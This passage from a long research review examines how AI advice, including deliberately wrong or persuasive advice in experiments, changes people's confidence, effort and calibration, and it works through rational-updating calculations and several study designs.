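However, the average effort score alone can't show that the tasks felt easier, because it combines five NASA-TLX questions, including one about feeling successful and one about feeling insecure. If the AI made people feel 1.5 points more successful and 1.5 points less insecure, and changed nothing else, their effort score would fall by 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 points, almost exactly the fall in the study. Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because *The efficiency-gain illusion* also found a broader pattern in which people expected the AI to save more effort than it did, and this pattern held for most of the questions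 separately.

The companion study also provides no evidence about wrong advice, because the researchers analyzed only responses that were correct or, for open-ended tasks, good enough. Most of the tasks involved producing something, such as a summary or a list of words, rather than choosing between options. When an AI writes a summary, it saves the user work that it would not save by recommending a job offer.

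Random assignment matters as much for measuring effort as for measuring confidence. When Yu and colleagues let people choose whether to use AI, those who worked without it reported slightly less effort than those who used it (1.99 compared with 2.11). When they assigned AI use at random, those without it reported more effort (2.36 compared with 1.74). The results probably differ because people who had a choice used AI more often for tasks they found harder, 57 per cent of the more difficult tasks compared with 38 per cent of the easier ones.

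AI help does not always reduce workload, even in studies with a comparison group. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, with an AI that made a move when they pressed a button, or with one that stepped in after they had been idle for a set time. Only time pressure differed detectably across the three groups. It was lowest for those working alone, at 4.5, compared with 5.4 and 5.5 for the groups with AI, though no pair of groups differed reliably. The earlier experiments with sham AIs also found little change in workload.

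### Recommending or responding

How hard a decision feels may depend on what the AI does. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, build a portfolio of investment funds. They first did this alone, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two AIs. One AI recommended funds to buy or sell. The other required people to write down their plan and then commented on it.

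| | Alone | AI that recommends | AI that comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | Not measured | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Time | 18.0 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Confident in the decision | 62% | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied once they saw the results | Not comparable | 43% | 67% |

Workload was slightly lower with the AI that recommended funds, but the 4.5-point gap is small compared with the variation between participants. The researchers ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. Writing the plan for the other AI took an average of 8.4 minutes, which explains nearly all of the difference in time and perhaps much of the difference in workload.

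Participants didn't rate their workload after the first round, so the study can't show whether either AI made investing feel easier than investing alone. The first round was also their introduction to the trading platform, and building a portfolio from nothing takes longer than revising one.

### When advice makes a decision harder

Advice can save users the work of finding an answer but add the work of judging it. One of the investors found the recommendations "actually more work" because he wanted to check every point. When an AI commented on his own plan instead, he had to check only a little, since he already understood the reasoning.

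Using AI sometimes adds more work than it saves. In one of the 24 tasks in the companion study by Yu and colleagues, people had to construct a logical argument with the same form as an example. People expected the AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone. GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow, and people spent far more time reading them than writing their requests.

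Advice can also give a person another option to weigh. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians how they would treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician saw four to six complicated cases, one of them without AI advice. Depending on the group, the AI recommended one treatment, listed two or three to consider, or listed some to avoid.

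In written comments, seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, said the AI had made them think harder or reconsider the case. One wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient" because it felt as if someone were judging the decision. Six others, five of whom had seen several options, described confusion or discomfort. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

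These are only a few comments from the 158 physicians who wrote any, and the main measures did not include a difficulty rating. But the comments suggest that a decision can become harder in a useful way. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent without AI, though the researchers could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Following every recommendation would have given them only 32 per cent. They often moved part of the way towards a poor recommendation and ended up with a better plan than the AI's.

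However, contradictory advice doesn't always feel like a burden. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Before answering, participants heard the opinion of a group of people, a supposed AI, or a supposed AI that gave reasons. A control group heard no opinion. On 12 of the dilemmas, the opinions went against what most people would choose.

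Venerina and colleagues expected this conflict to show up as tension and effort. But negative emotions rose by about the same amount in all four groups, including the control group. Workload did not differ detectably between the three groups that heard opinions, and they report no workload figure for the control group, so it is unknown whether hearing an opinion affects workload. They suggest that the dilemmas may have upset everyone so much that the scale could not detect any other effect. One participant, who had heard the AI's reasons, thought it would have been "more difficult for me to choose without it".

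The table ranks this evidence by how directly it bears on whether AI advice makes a decision feel easier or harder.

| Study | What people rated | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stoffel and colleagues | How difficult it was to decide | Advice from an AI, and correct advice |
| Yu and colleagues, companion study | Effort, with and without AI | A difficulty question, and wrong answers |
| *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* | Workload, with and without AI | A difficulty question |
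| Reicherts and colleagues | Workload with two kinds of AI | A workload rating without AI |
| Venerina and colleagues | Workload after others' opinions | A workload figure without opinions |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Nothing directly, only written comments | Any rating of difficulty or effort |

The sepsis experiment comes last only because it did not ask participants how difficult each decision felt. It included cases with no advice, good advice and poor advice, so adding that question after each case would have made it the best test of the six.

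### Are difficulty and confidence the same feeling?

Some evidence suggests that people simply feel surer when a decision feels easier, in which case researchers could ask about confidence alone. People estimating crowd sizes were slower and less confident on the harder photographs, and AI advice raised confidence most on the dog pictures that people found hardest to classify.

The moving-dots experiment by Van der Biest and colleagues shows a similar link between confidence and speed. On hard trials with correct advice, people who sided with the advisor decided 259 milliseconds faster than people who didn't. With wrong advice, they were 105 milliseconds slower. Splitting these differences in the same way as the confidence ratings gives:

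r + s = 259

r − s = 105

Being right was therefore associated with deciding 182 milliseconds faster, and agreeing with the advisor with deciding 77 milliseconds faster. Being right was also associated with about 10 points more confidence, and agreeing with the advisor with about 3 points more. For both speed and confidence, the difference associated with being right was two or three times as large, which is what we would expect if quick decisions feel easy and people are more confident in easy decisions. But speed is only a rough sign of ease, and this calculation has the same weakness as the earlier one.

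Advice can also affect perceived difficulty and confidence differently. Someone who copies an AI's answer about an obscure film may find the question easy but still doubt the answer because she has no way to check it. A GP who refuses to prescribe antibiotics against a specialist's advice may find the decision hard but end up certain that he was right. Stoffel and colleagues did not ask about confidence, so it is unknown whether their GPs felt this way.

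Effort can raise or lower confidence, depending on how people interpret it. If a woman spends an evening comparing treatments, she may take the struggle as a sign that she doesn't understand them or that she has been thorough. Both reactions appear in *PreCare* (2025), a study of AI assistants for advance care planning, in which people decide what medical care they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. One participant said that reviewing everything before the final decision made them "more confident and grounded". Another said the assistants "made me realize that I didn't fully understand my options", which lowered their confidence and frustrated them.

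The second participant may have benefited from this, if they really had misunderstood their options. An assistant that exposes gaps in people's understanding could make decisions feel harder and leave people less sure, while improving their decisions.

To test whether confidence and difficulty ratings measure different feelings, researchers can check whether different changes move the two ratings in the same proportion. A weak correlation between the ratings is poorer evidence, because it could arise just from people using rating scales inconsistently. Suppose showing people an answer raises confidence by 20 points out of 100 and lowers difficulty by 2 points out of 7. If both ratings reflect one feeling, anything else that raises confidence by 10 points should lower difficulty by about 1. If asking people to write out their reasons raises confidence by 10 points but makes the decision feel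 harder, the ratings must reflect at least partly different feelings.

Until researchers run such tests, a rise in confidence is weak evidence that a decision felt easier. The people who became 46 points more confident about film trivia may have found the questions much easier with an AI's answer, but their confidence ratings can't establish that.

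## Why confidence rises, and when the rise is a mistake

A person who becomes more confident in a wrong answer after reading an AI's advice is mistaken about the answer, but the increase in confidence may not be a mistake. That depends on what the person could reasonably have believed about the AI.

### The case for calling it an error

The argument is short:

1. The AI's advice was wrong.
2. The advice made people more confident.
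3. So the added confidence was unwarranted.

The film experiments support both premises. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong.

But the conclusion needs a further assumption, that people's confidence should depend on whether a particular piece of advice is right. Suppose a woman glances at a station clock that kept good time for years but stopped an hour ago. She is wrong about the time, but it is reasonable for her to feel sure, given the clock's record and no sign that it had stopped. Similarly, someone who can't check an AI's answer can at best base their confidence on how often the AI is right in general.

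Participants in the film experiments had little information about the model. The researchers never showed them its name, so they couldn't have looked up its record.

### How sure should a rational user be?

An example shows how much confidence is justified for such a user. Each question has two possible answers. The user alone is right 60 per cent of the time, and the AI is right 77 per cent of the time, like the image-recognition program in the photograph study. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong. The user knows all this but can't tell whether any given answer is correct.

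Out of 100 questions, on average:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 46.2 | 13.8 |
| User wrong | 30.8 | 9.2 |

With only two answers to choose from, the user and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. That happens on 55.4 questions, and they are right on 46.2 of these, so the user's confidence when they agree should be 46.2 ÷ 55.4 = 0.83. They disagree on the other 44.6 questions. The AI is right on 30.8 of those, so the user should switch to its answer, with a confidence of 30.8 ÷ 44.6 = 0.69.

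Both figures are above 0.60, so the advice should make this user more confident even when it contradicts them. Marcoccia and colleagues were surprised that confidence rose after conflicting advice, but by this calculation the rise is justified for someone who wasn't very sure to begin with.

Correct advice agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time and wrong advice 40 per cent of the time. The average warranted confidence is therefore:

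With correct advice: 0.6 × 0.834 + 0.4 × 0.691 = 0.78

With wrong advice: 0.4 × 0.834 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.75

A perfectly rational user's confidence rises by about 18 points after correct advice and about 15 points after wrong advice. Receiving advice therefore raises confidence a lot, and it makes almost no difference whether the advice is correct. The people in the puzzle experiment responded similarly, with confidence rising by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

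This user's final answer always matches the AI's. On the questions the AI gets wrong, they are 75 per cent confident and never right. But across all 100 questions, their average confidence and their accuracy are both 77 per cent, so they are perfectly calibrated. A researcher who tested them only on the questions the AI gets wrong would record 75 percentage points of overconfidence, even though the user had made no mistake in reasoning.

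The result changes with how much the user knows. The table keeps the AI's accuracy at 77 per cent.

| User's accuracy alone | Confidence when the AI agrees | Confidence after switching | Average with correct advice | Average with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

For someone who is guessing, confidence should change by the same amount whether the advice is correct or wrong. For someone who is right 75 per cent of the time, correct advice should raise confidence by 6 points and wrong advice should lower it by 13. This fits the patterns reported earlier, in which confidence tended to rise most where people started out unsure, and wrong advice lowered clinicians' confidence in two medical studies.

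Independence is a strong assumption. If the AI made mistakes only on questions the user also got wrong, agreement would justify confidence of 0.60 ÷ 0.83 = 0.72. A user who treated this AI as an independent second opinion would be overconfident by 11 percentage points whenever the two agreed.

### Where the mistake could lie

People in the experiments may have been irrational, but a rise in confidence after wrong advice isn't enough to show it. The rise is a mistake if they believe the AI is more reliable than they have reason to think, or if they are more confident than their belief about its reliability justifies.

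The unpaid film participants' confidence with AI averaged 76 out of 100. That would be reasonable for someone who had no idea of the answer but believed the AI was right about three quarters of the time on such questions. The AI was right on about a tenth of them at most. An estimate of three quarters may have been too optimistic, but it wasn't absurd, because people bring expectations from other systems, and the newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Nobody asked the participants how often they thought the AI was right, so the experiment can't show whether they overestimated its accuracy or were more confident than their own estimate justified.

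Participants asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when they were paid for accuracy, which is some evidence of carelessness. Someone who really thinks the AI is right three quarters of the time has reason to consult it when right answers earn money, because asking is free. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI had made people less willing to use their own judgment, but no less able to.

 

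People can also be overconfident when AI advice improves their performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarizes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first experiment, those with a language model scored about 3 points above a reference group but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves more than strong ones do, but with AI this difference shrank or disappeared. One would expect this if people judged their scores largely by what they thought the AI could do, since they all had the same AI.

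Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, examine when and how advice makes overconfidence worse. They distinguish a person's best guess from the probabilities he or she assigns to the possible answers, because advice can improve the guess while making the probabilities less accurate. Suppose a man guesses that a bridge was built in 1900 and is 90 per cent sure that he is within 40 years. An advisor suggests 1920. He moves his guess to 1910 and, reassured that they roughly agree, is now 90 per cent sure that he is within 15 years. The bridge was built in 1935. His guess is ten years closer, but his new range of 1895 to 1925 misses the right answer, which his old range included.

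### Fluent answers and the threshold for answering

One of several explanations that compete with rational updating concerns when people decide they know enough to answer. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) found that people report their memories much more accurately when they are free to withhold answers, though they usually report fewer correct ones. The extent of this depends on the reward for accuracy and on how well people can tell their good memories from their bad ones.

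On this view, a person answers when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers that threshold, which would explain why "I don't know" responses almost disappeared in the film experiments.

A lower threshold for answering can't explain the rise in confidence by itself. If someone who used to answer only when at least 50 per cent sure now answers when 20 per cent sure, the added answers are ones they doubt, so their average confidence in the answers they give should fall. In the film experiment, average confidence roughly doubled, even after a correction for declined questions. The AI must therefore have raised confidence as well, whatever it did to the threshold. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency also inflates confidence, but they leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt they had less to lose by committing to an answer,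 or stopped noticing their own uncertainty.

There is better evidence that fluency affects users' confidence. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A rational user would not become more confident because of extra length that carried no information.

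Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared AI advice given in conversation with answers given without reasons. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then reconsidered five of them with advice. In the third of four experiments, which included 420 students, some discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only one line stating "the correct answer". On the last question, which each student had first answered correctly and with great confidence, the AI's advice was always wrong. After a conversation, 42 per cent of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent after the single line.

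Including an argument increased the effect a good deal, but an answer alone still influenced people, so fluent prose can't be the whole explanation. The sham-AI studies also suggest this, since participants expected to do better with an AI that gave them nothing to read.

### Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

People may also mistake what they can look up for what they know. Marcoccia and colleagues cite Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) for the finding that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things, and Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) for the broader finding that outside help makes people overconfident. Psychologists usually explain such results through *transactive memory*, in which people who share the work of remembering confuse a partner's knowledge with their own.

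Unlike rational updating, this explanation implies that people also become more confident in their own ability. A rational user who copies "a capuchin monkey" from the AI may feel sure of the answer, but has no reason to think they know more about films. Someone who has confused the AI's knowledge with their own would also expect to do well on new questions without the AI. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away and asking people to predict their next score.

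The evidence is mixed on whether people confuse the AI's ability with their own. In the randomized planning experiment, advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI, although the question measuring self-confidence was ambiguous. In the puzzle experiment, people were less confident on the one puzzle they did without the chat, so at least some of their confidence depended on having the AI at hand. The confusion seems more likely after someone has read an explanation than after they have copied the name of an animal.

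### Borrowed confidence

People may also take on the confidence an AI expresses. Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns*, a randomized experiment that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also summarizes. Participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the AI's expressed confidence, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. Telling participants whether they were right reduced the effect but did not remove it.

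Following an AI's stated confidence can be sensible if the AI tends to be right when it claims to be sure. It is harder to justify an effect that lasts after the AI is gone, because an AI's certainty about one question is weak evidence of how well a person will judge the next one alone. A stricter test of whether users respond rationally would choose the displayed confidence at random and tell participants so. Rational users would ignore it, so any remaining influence would suggest that people were absorbing the AI's confidence without a good reason.

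Many AI answers state no level of confidence, but people may infer one. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guess how confident the agent was. The agent was supposedly another person or a robot, but the researchers generated both agents' choices in the same way.

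| What participants watched | Confidence read into the person | Confidence read into the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images, human-like timing, "robot" | 46 | 54 |
| Images, machine-like timing, "robot" | 52 | 64 |
| Images, machine-like timing, "algorithm" | 48 | 57 |
| Comparing countries' populations, "algorithm" | 59 | 63 |

When the agents judged emotions in faces, there was no overall difference. Colombatto and Fleming took this to suggest that the gap comes from what people think AI is good at. In their last experiment, 57 participants first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79 per cent of the time and another 54 per cent. The two algorithms then performed equally well, but participants still attributed more confidence to the one with the better record (59 versus 55). Beliefs about accuracy therefore cause at least part of the effect, which brings this explanation close to the rational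 one.

In these ratings, participants judged the agent's confidence, not their own. If people attributed extra confidence to an AI and became more confident themselves as a result, the same advice should make them surer when it is labeled as coming from an AI than from a human. In the sports forecasts, the label made almost no difference, so the confidence people attribute to AI probably contributes little to their own.

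### Do users learn from repeated errors?

A rational user's trust should depend on the AI's record, so an AI that keeps making mistakes should lose influence. Jones and colleagues tested this by having the AI argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always contradicted the student. The table shows how many students adopted its answer in the first two experiments, where the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about.

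| The AI's first four answers | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students learned whether to trust the AI when they were told the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The two columns come from experiments run at different times, but the third experiment assigned feedback at random and gave the same result. With feedback, 67 per cent of students followed the previously reliable AI and 21 per cent followed the unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

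The students' failure to learn without feedback may partly reflect the study's design. The researchers picked questions on which students felt sure but were right only half the time, and the AI agreed with each student on two questions and disagreed on two. A perfect AI and a useless one therefore had the same record of agreement with the student. Jones and colleagues note that people did learn about advisors without feedback in two older studies, and suggest that their own design removed one of the clues those people had used.

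The quality of the arguments did give students another clue, though. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback gave in to 81 per cent of the true answers that contradicted them and 48 per cent of the false ones, so they often recognized a bad argument. But after rejecting one, they were no more suspicious of the AI in the fifth conversation, though a rational user would have been.

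This ability to recognize bad arguments also depended on how confident people had been. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of only about 1 percentage point among people with a confidence of 50, and about 17 points among those with a confidence of 90. The assumption that users can't tell whether advice is right is therefore realistic for unsure people, who are also the most likely to ask for it.

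Following an AI after learning that it had been wrong four times, as 61 per cent did, could be rational for someone with enough good experience of AI. If a student's trust rests on the equivalent of eight right answers out of ten, four more errors bring the record to 8 out of 14, or 57 per cent, which is still better than a guess. If it rests on four out of five, the record falls to 4 out of 9, which is worse than a guess, and the student should stop following the AI. But the students who followed it rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 in a questionnaire afterwards. Many seem to have followed an AI they considered unreliable, although the fifth conversation may have affected their ratings.

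Their confidence also rose sharply. Across the three groups with feedback in the first experiment, confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. The researchers treat 0 on this scale as a pure guess between two answers, so the ratings correspond to about a 60 and an 88 per cent chance of being right. By the earlier calculation, if a user starts at 60 per cent and the AI disagrees, the user should become 88 per cent confident in the AI's answer only if the AI is right about 92 per cent of the time.

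Some of that rise is unrelated to the advice. The researchers chose the fifth question because the student had been unusually unsure of it, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again. Students' average confidence over all the questions was about 65, so this tendency could explain a substantial part of the increase. No group answered a second time without advice, so we can't tell how much it explains.

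The last experiment suggests that trust in AI starts high. When an advisor first contradicted them, participants adopted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50 per cent of the time if it was another person, though nobody told them which it was. After a good record, participants didn't reliably adopt the AI's answers more often than they had at first, and after a mixed record they adopted them less often. Outside the laboratory, people may rarely get the feedback that would correct them, because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

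### Which explanations the data exclude

The experiments show that confidence does not rise only because people recognize good advice, or only because they lower their threshold for answering. They also make it unlikely that the AI label causes the largest rises. Jones and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the idea that users track an AI's performance accurately and act on what they learn, since students ignored errors they had partly noticed.

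A weaker version of the rational account is still plausible. People may expect AI to be right most of the time, which would make it reasonable to feel more confident when an unfamiliar system advises them, even if they are slow to revise that expectation. Fluent language could also raise their confidence, as could picking up the AI's confident tone or mistaking its knowledge for their own. No experiment so far has measured how much each of these contributes.

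Telling participants how reliable the AI is would help separate these. Cohen and colleagues showed their students the AI's past accuracy and found that its answers did not change the students' confidence, but they had no comparison group that saw a different accuracy figure.

Researchers could truthfully tell one group that the AI is right on 50 per cent of a set of two-choice questions, and another group that it is right on 77 per cent. For a user who is right 60 per cent of the time alone, the first AI is no better than chance and justifies no change in confidence, while the second justifies an average rise of 17 percentage points. If confidence in the first group rose more than it does when people answer twice without advice, the extra rise would be a mistake. Users could not justify it by overestimating the AI, because they had been told its accuracy.

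## When and how the advice is shown

A company that builds an AI assistant can decide when the advice appears, whether it comes with a level of certainty or an explanation, and whether the assistant sometimes gives no advice, though it can't decide what users believe about AI. If one of these design choices changes how much users' confidence rises, that is also a clue to why it rises.

Calibration on individual answers improves only when users become more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. If a man is 80 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, a general warning about AI errors might lower his confidence to 60 per cent on every answer. His average confidence would then match his accuracy, but he still wouldn't know which four answers to check. A better display might leave his confidence at 80 per cent on the right answers and lower it to 30 per cent on the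 wrong ones. His average would again be 60 per cent, and he would know which answers to check. The general warning would also start to do harm if the AI improved, because he would go on doubting answers that were nearly all right.

### Answering before the advice appears

Many experiments ask for an answer before showing advice so that researchers can measure the advice's influence. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested whether answering first also protects people from bad advice. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were in the main analysis. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

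One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the tasks. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, based on the assumption that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

Yan randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and answered again. The second saw the recommendation with the scenario, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise. The third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were sound and half contained a deliberate error.

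| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Odds of a right answer with misleading advice, relative to no AI | 1.125 | 0.577 |
| Confidence minus accuracy with misleading advice (0 to 1) | 0.170 | 0.320 |

The odds ratios imply that the group without AI got roughly half of the scenarios right. Misleading advice made people who saw it before answering do clearly worse than that, while people who answered first did about as well as the group without AI. However, Yan warns that this comparison is not purely causal, because the group without AI was prompted to reread each scenario before the final answer and the group that answered first was not.

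The comparison between the two AI groups is firmer, but it doesn't isolate timing either. People who answered first saw the advice later, but they also had to work out their own answer and may have felt committed to it, which could have made them reject good advice. The study found no reliable sign of this, though it was too small to rule out a modest loss.

The smaller excess of confidence might suggest that answering first made people more cautious, but the detailed figures point to another explanation. Average confidence in right answers was 0.767 in both groups. In wrong answers, it was 0.633 among people who answered first and 0.648 among people who saw the advice first. Weighting these by the shares of right and wrong answers gives the average confidence with misleading advice:

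Answered first: 0.535 × 0.767 + 0.465 × 0.633 = 0.70

Saw the advice first: 0.373 × 0.767 + 0.627 × 0.648 = 0.69

The two groups were equally confident, but people who answered first were less overconfident because they got more answers right. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was about the same in both groups.

In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers who read misleading advice after forming a view ended up as confident as those who read it before. This is slight evidence against the idea that wrong answers in the film experiments raised confidence so much because they arrived before people had thought. But the trainee teachers probably had some opinion about a classroom even when the advice came first, unlike people asked about the color of a cartoon turtle. Yan's main results also don't include a confidence figure for the group without AI, so it is unknown whether the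 advice raised confidence at all.

The order also matters when an AI's text appears alongside other sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying a friend four products, including a camera and garbage bags. Participants read each product's description, then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers prepared a positive and a negative version of each summary by changing its judgments but keeping its structure.

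On a five-point scale, Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the summary anchors people's judgment when it comes first. A simpler explanation also fits the results. It is that people who have just read the reviews have little to learn from a summary of them, while people who read the summary first still get new details from the reviews.

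Wang and colleagues did not measure confidence, and a product has no correct rating, so their experiment can't show an effect on calibration. The closest measure was an optional question about whether people had all the information they needed. Among those who answered, 89 per cent felt they had enough when the summary and reviews agreed, compared with 81 per cent when they conflicted.

### How certain the AI claims to be

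Showing an AI's certainty could help users judge which of its answers deserve confidence, if the AI is right more often when its stated certainty is high. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, examined what happens when it isn't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident in it. They could then change their own answer.

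The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. Its stated confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was mismatched on seven and moderate on the remaining five.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by only 2 on the mismatched ones. People were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one when the AI's stated confidence was high, and much more likely to reject the AI's right answer when its stated confidence was low.

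Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's stated confidence didn't fit, based partly on usefulness ratings that were slightly higher for advice on the matched puzzles (2.21 out of 4) than on the mismatched ones (2.09). But the accuracy results could also arise if people simply followed the AI when it claimed high confidence and ignored it when it claimed low confidence. They would then adopt right answers and ignore wrong ones on the matched puzzles, but do the reverse on the mismatched puzzles and gain little or nothing. The usefulness ratings also depended more on the stated confidence than on whether it fit, averaging 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

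People therefore seem to have trusted the AI's stated confidence, although it was a poor guide to the AI's correctness over the whole experiment. Excluding the moderate statements, stated confidence matched correctness on only eight of 15 puzzles, which is close to chance. All participants also saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the contrast.

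Participants rated their own confidence before and after the advice, but Fregosi and colleagues report these ratings only as part of a combined measure of reliance. Their results show that the AI's stated certainty influences which answers people adopt, but not whether it influences how sure they feel. The best evidence on that is the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, where people's confidence followed the AI's.

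If users do adopt the AI's stated confidence, its value depends entirely on how informative it is. Take an invented AI that answers 100 questions. It claims 90 per cent confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 50 per cent confidence in the other 40, of which 20 are right. A user who copies both its answers and its confidence has an average confidence of 74, the same as their accuracy. Their average is about 79 on the right answers and 59 on the wrong ones:

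Right: (54 × 90 + 20 × 50) ÷ 74 = 79

Wrong: (6 × 90 + 20 × 50) ÷ 26 = 59

A user who knew only the AI's overall accuracy would be 74 per cent sure of every answer. Showing the AI's stated confidence leaves the user's average confidence unchanged, but makes the user more confident, on average, in right answers than in wrong ones. If the same AI assigned its two confidence levels at random, the user's average would still be 74 per cent, with no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

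This is why average confidence can't show whether displaying the AI's certainty helps. In the photograph study by Taudien and colleagues, people were slightly less sure when they saw the AI's certainty along with its suggestion than when they saw only the suggestion. They may have become less sure about the photographs where doubt was warranted, or slightly less sure about all of them.

### Explanations

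An explanation might help people judge an answer or just make it sound better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes three common forms: highlighting the parts of a text that most influenced the model, giving reasons in ordinary language, and showing step-by-step reasoning before the answer. It warns that any of these can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, which can give users unwarranted confidence.

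Most of the evidence suggests that explanations raise confidence generally, as in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues.

An explanation can improve calibration only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong, and if the user knows enough to notice. The unsure students in Jones and colleagues' experiments rarely noticed. Explanations may therefore be least useful as a check for unsure users, who need one most.

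### A request to reflect

Designers can leave the advice unchanged and ask users to think about it before they decide. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this with 342 undergraduates at another Chinese university. The students did 24 tasks, such as solving short probability problems, reading graphs and judging whether a claim was reliable. For each task, they gave an answer and rated their confidence, then later gave a final answer and a second rating.

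Ren randomly assigned the students to three groups of 114. One group had no AI between the two answers. Another discussed each question with ChatGPT, sending up to three messages. The third did the same and then answered three questions in writing about their own reason for the answer, which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation. ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time.

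| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Confidence before (0 to 100) | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Final confidence | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

Unlike many two-step experiments, this one included a group that answered twice without AI. Those students' confidence rose by 1.5 points, compared with 8.9 points for students who used ChatGPT, so having a second chance to answer explains little of the rise in the ChatGPT group.

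With reflection, confidence rose by 5.6 points. Confidence rose by 1.5 points even without advice, and subtracting that leaves a gain of 7.4 points from ChatGPT alone and 4.1 points from ChatGPT with reflection. So a little under half of the added confidence disappeared when students had to examine the answer, which suggests that some of it had depended on their not examining it.

The questions may also have hinted that the recommendations could be wrong, by asking what would make someone reject them. Students in the reflection group also spent longer on each task, an average of 105 seconds compared with 86. A group that spent the same time on neutral questions would help separate the effects of reflection, suggestion and delay.

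Reflection probably did not improve average calibration. Students with ChatGPT alone were overconfident by only 3.7 points, because most of their added confidence came with added accuracy. Those who reflected were underconfident by 2.8 points, which is not much closer to their actual accuracy. Ren reports final confidence only as an average over right and wrong answers, so reflection may have lowered confidence equally on both. The change in behavior was more selective, as students who reflected accepted wrong advice less often, while both AI groups often followed correct advice.

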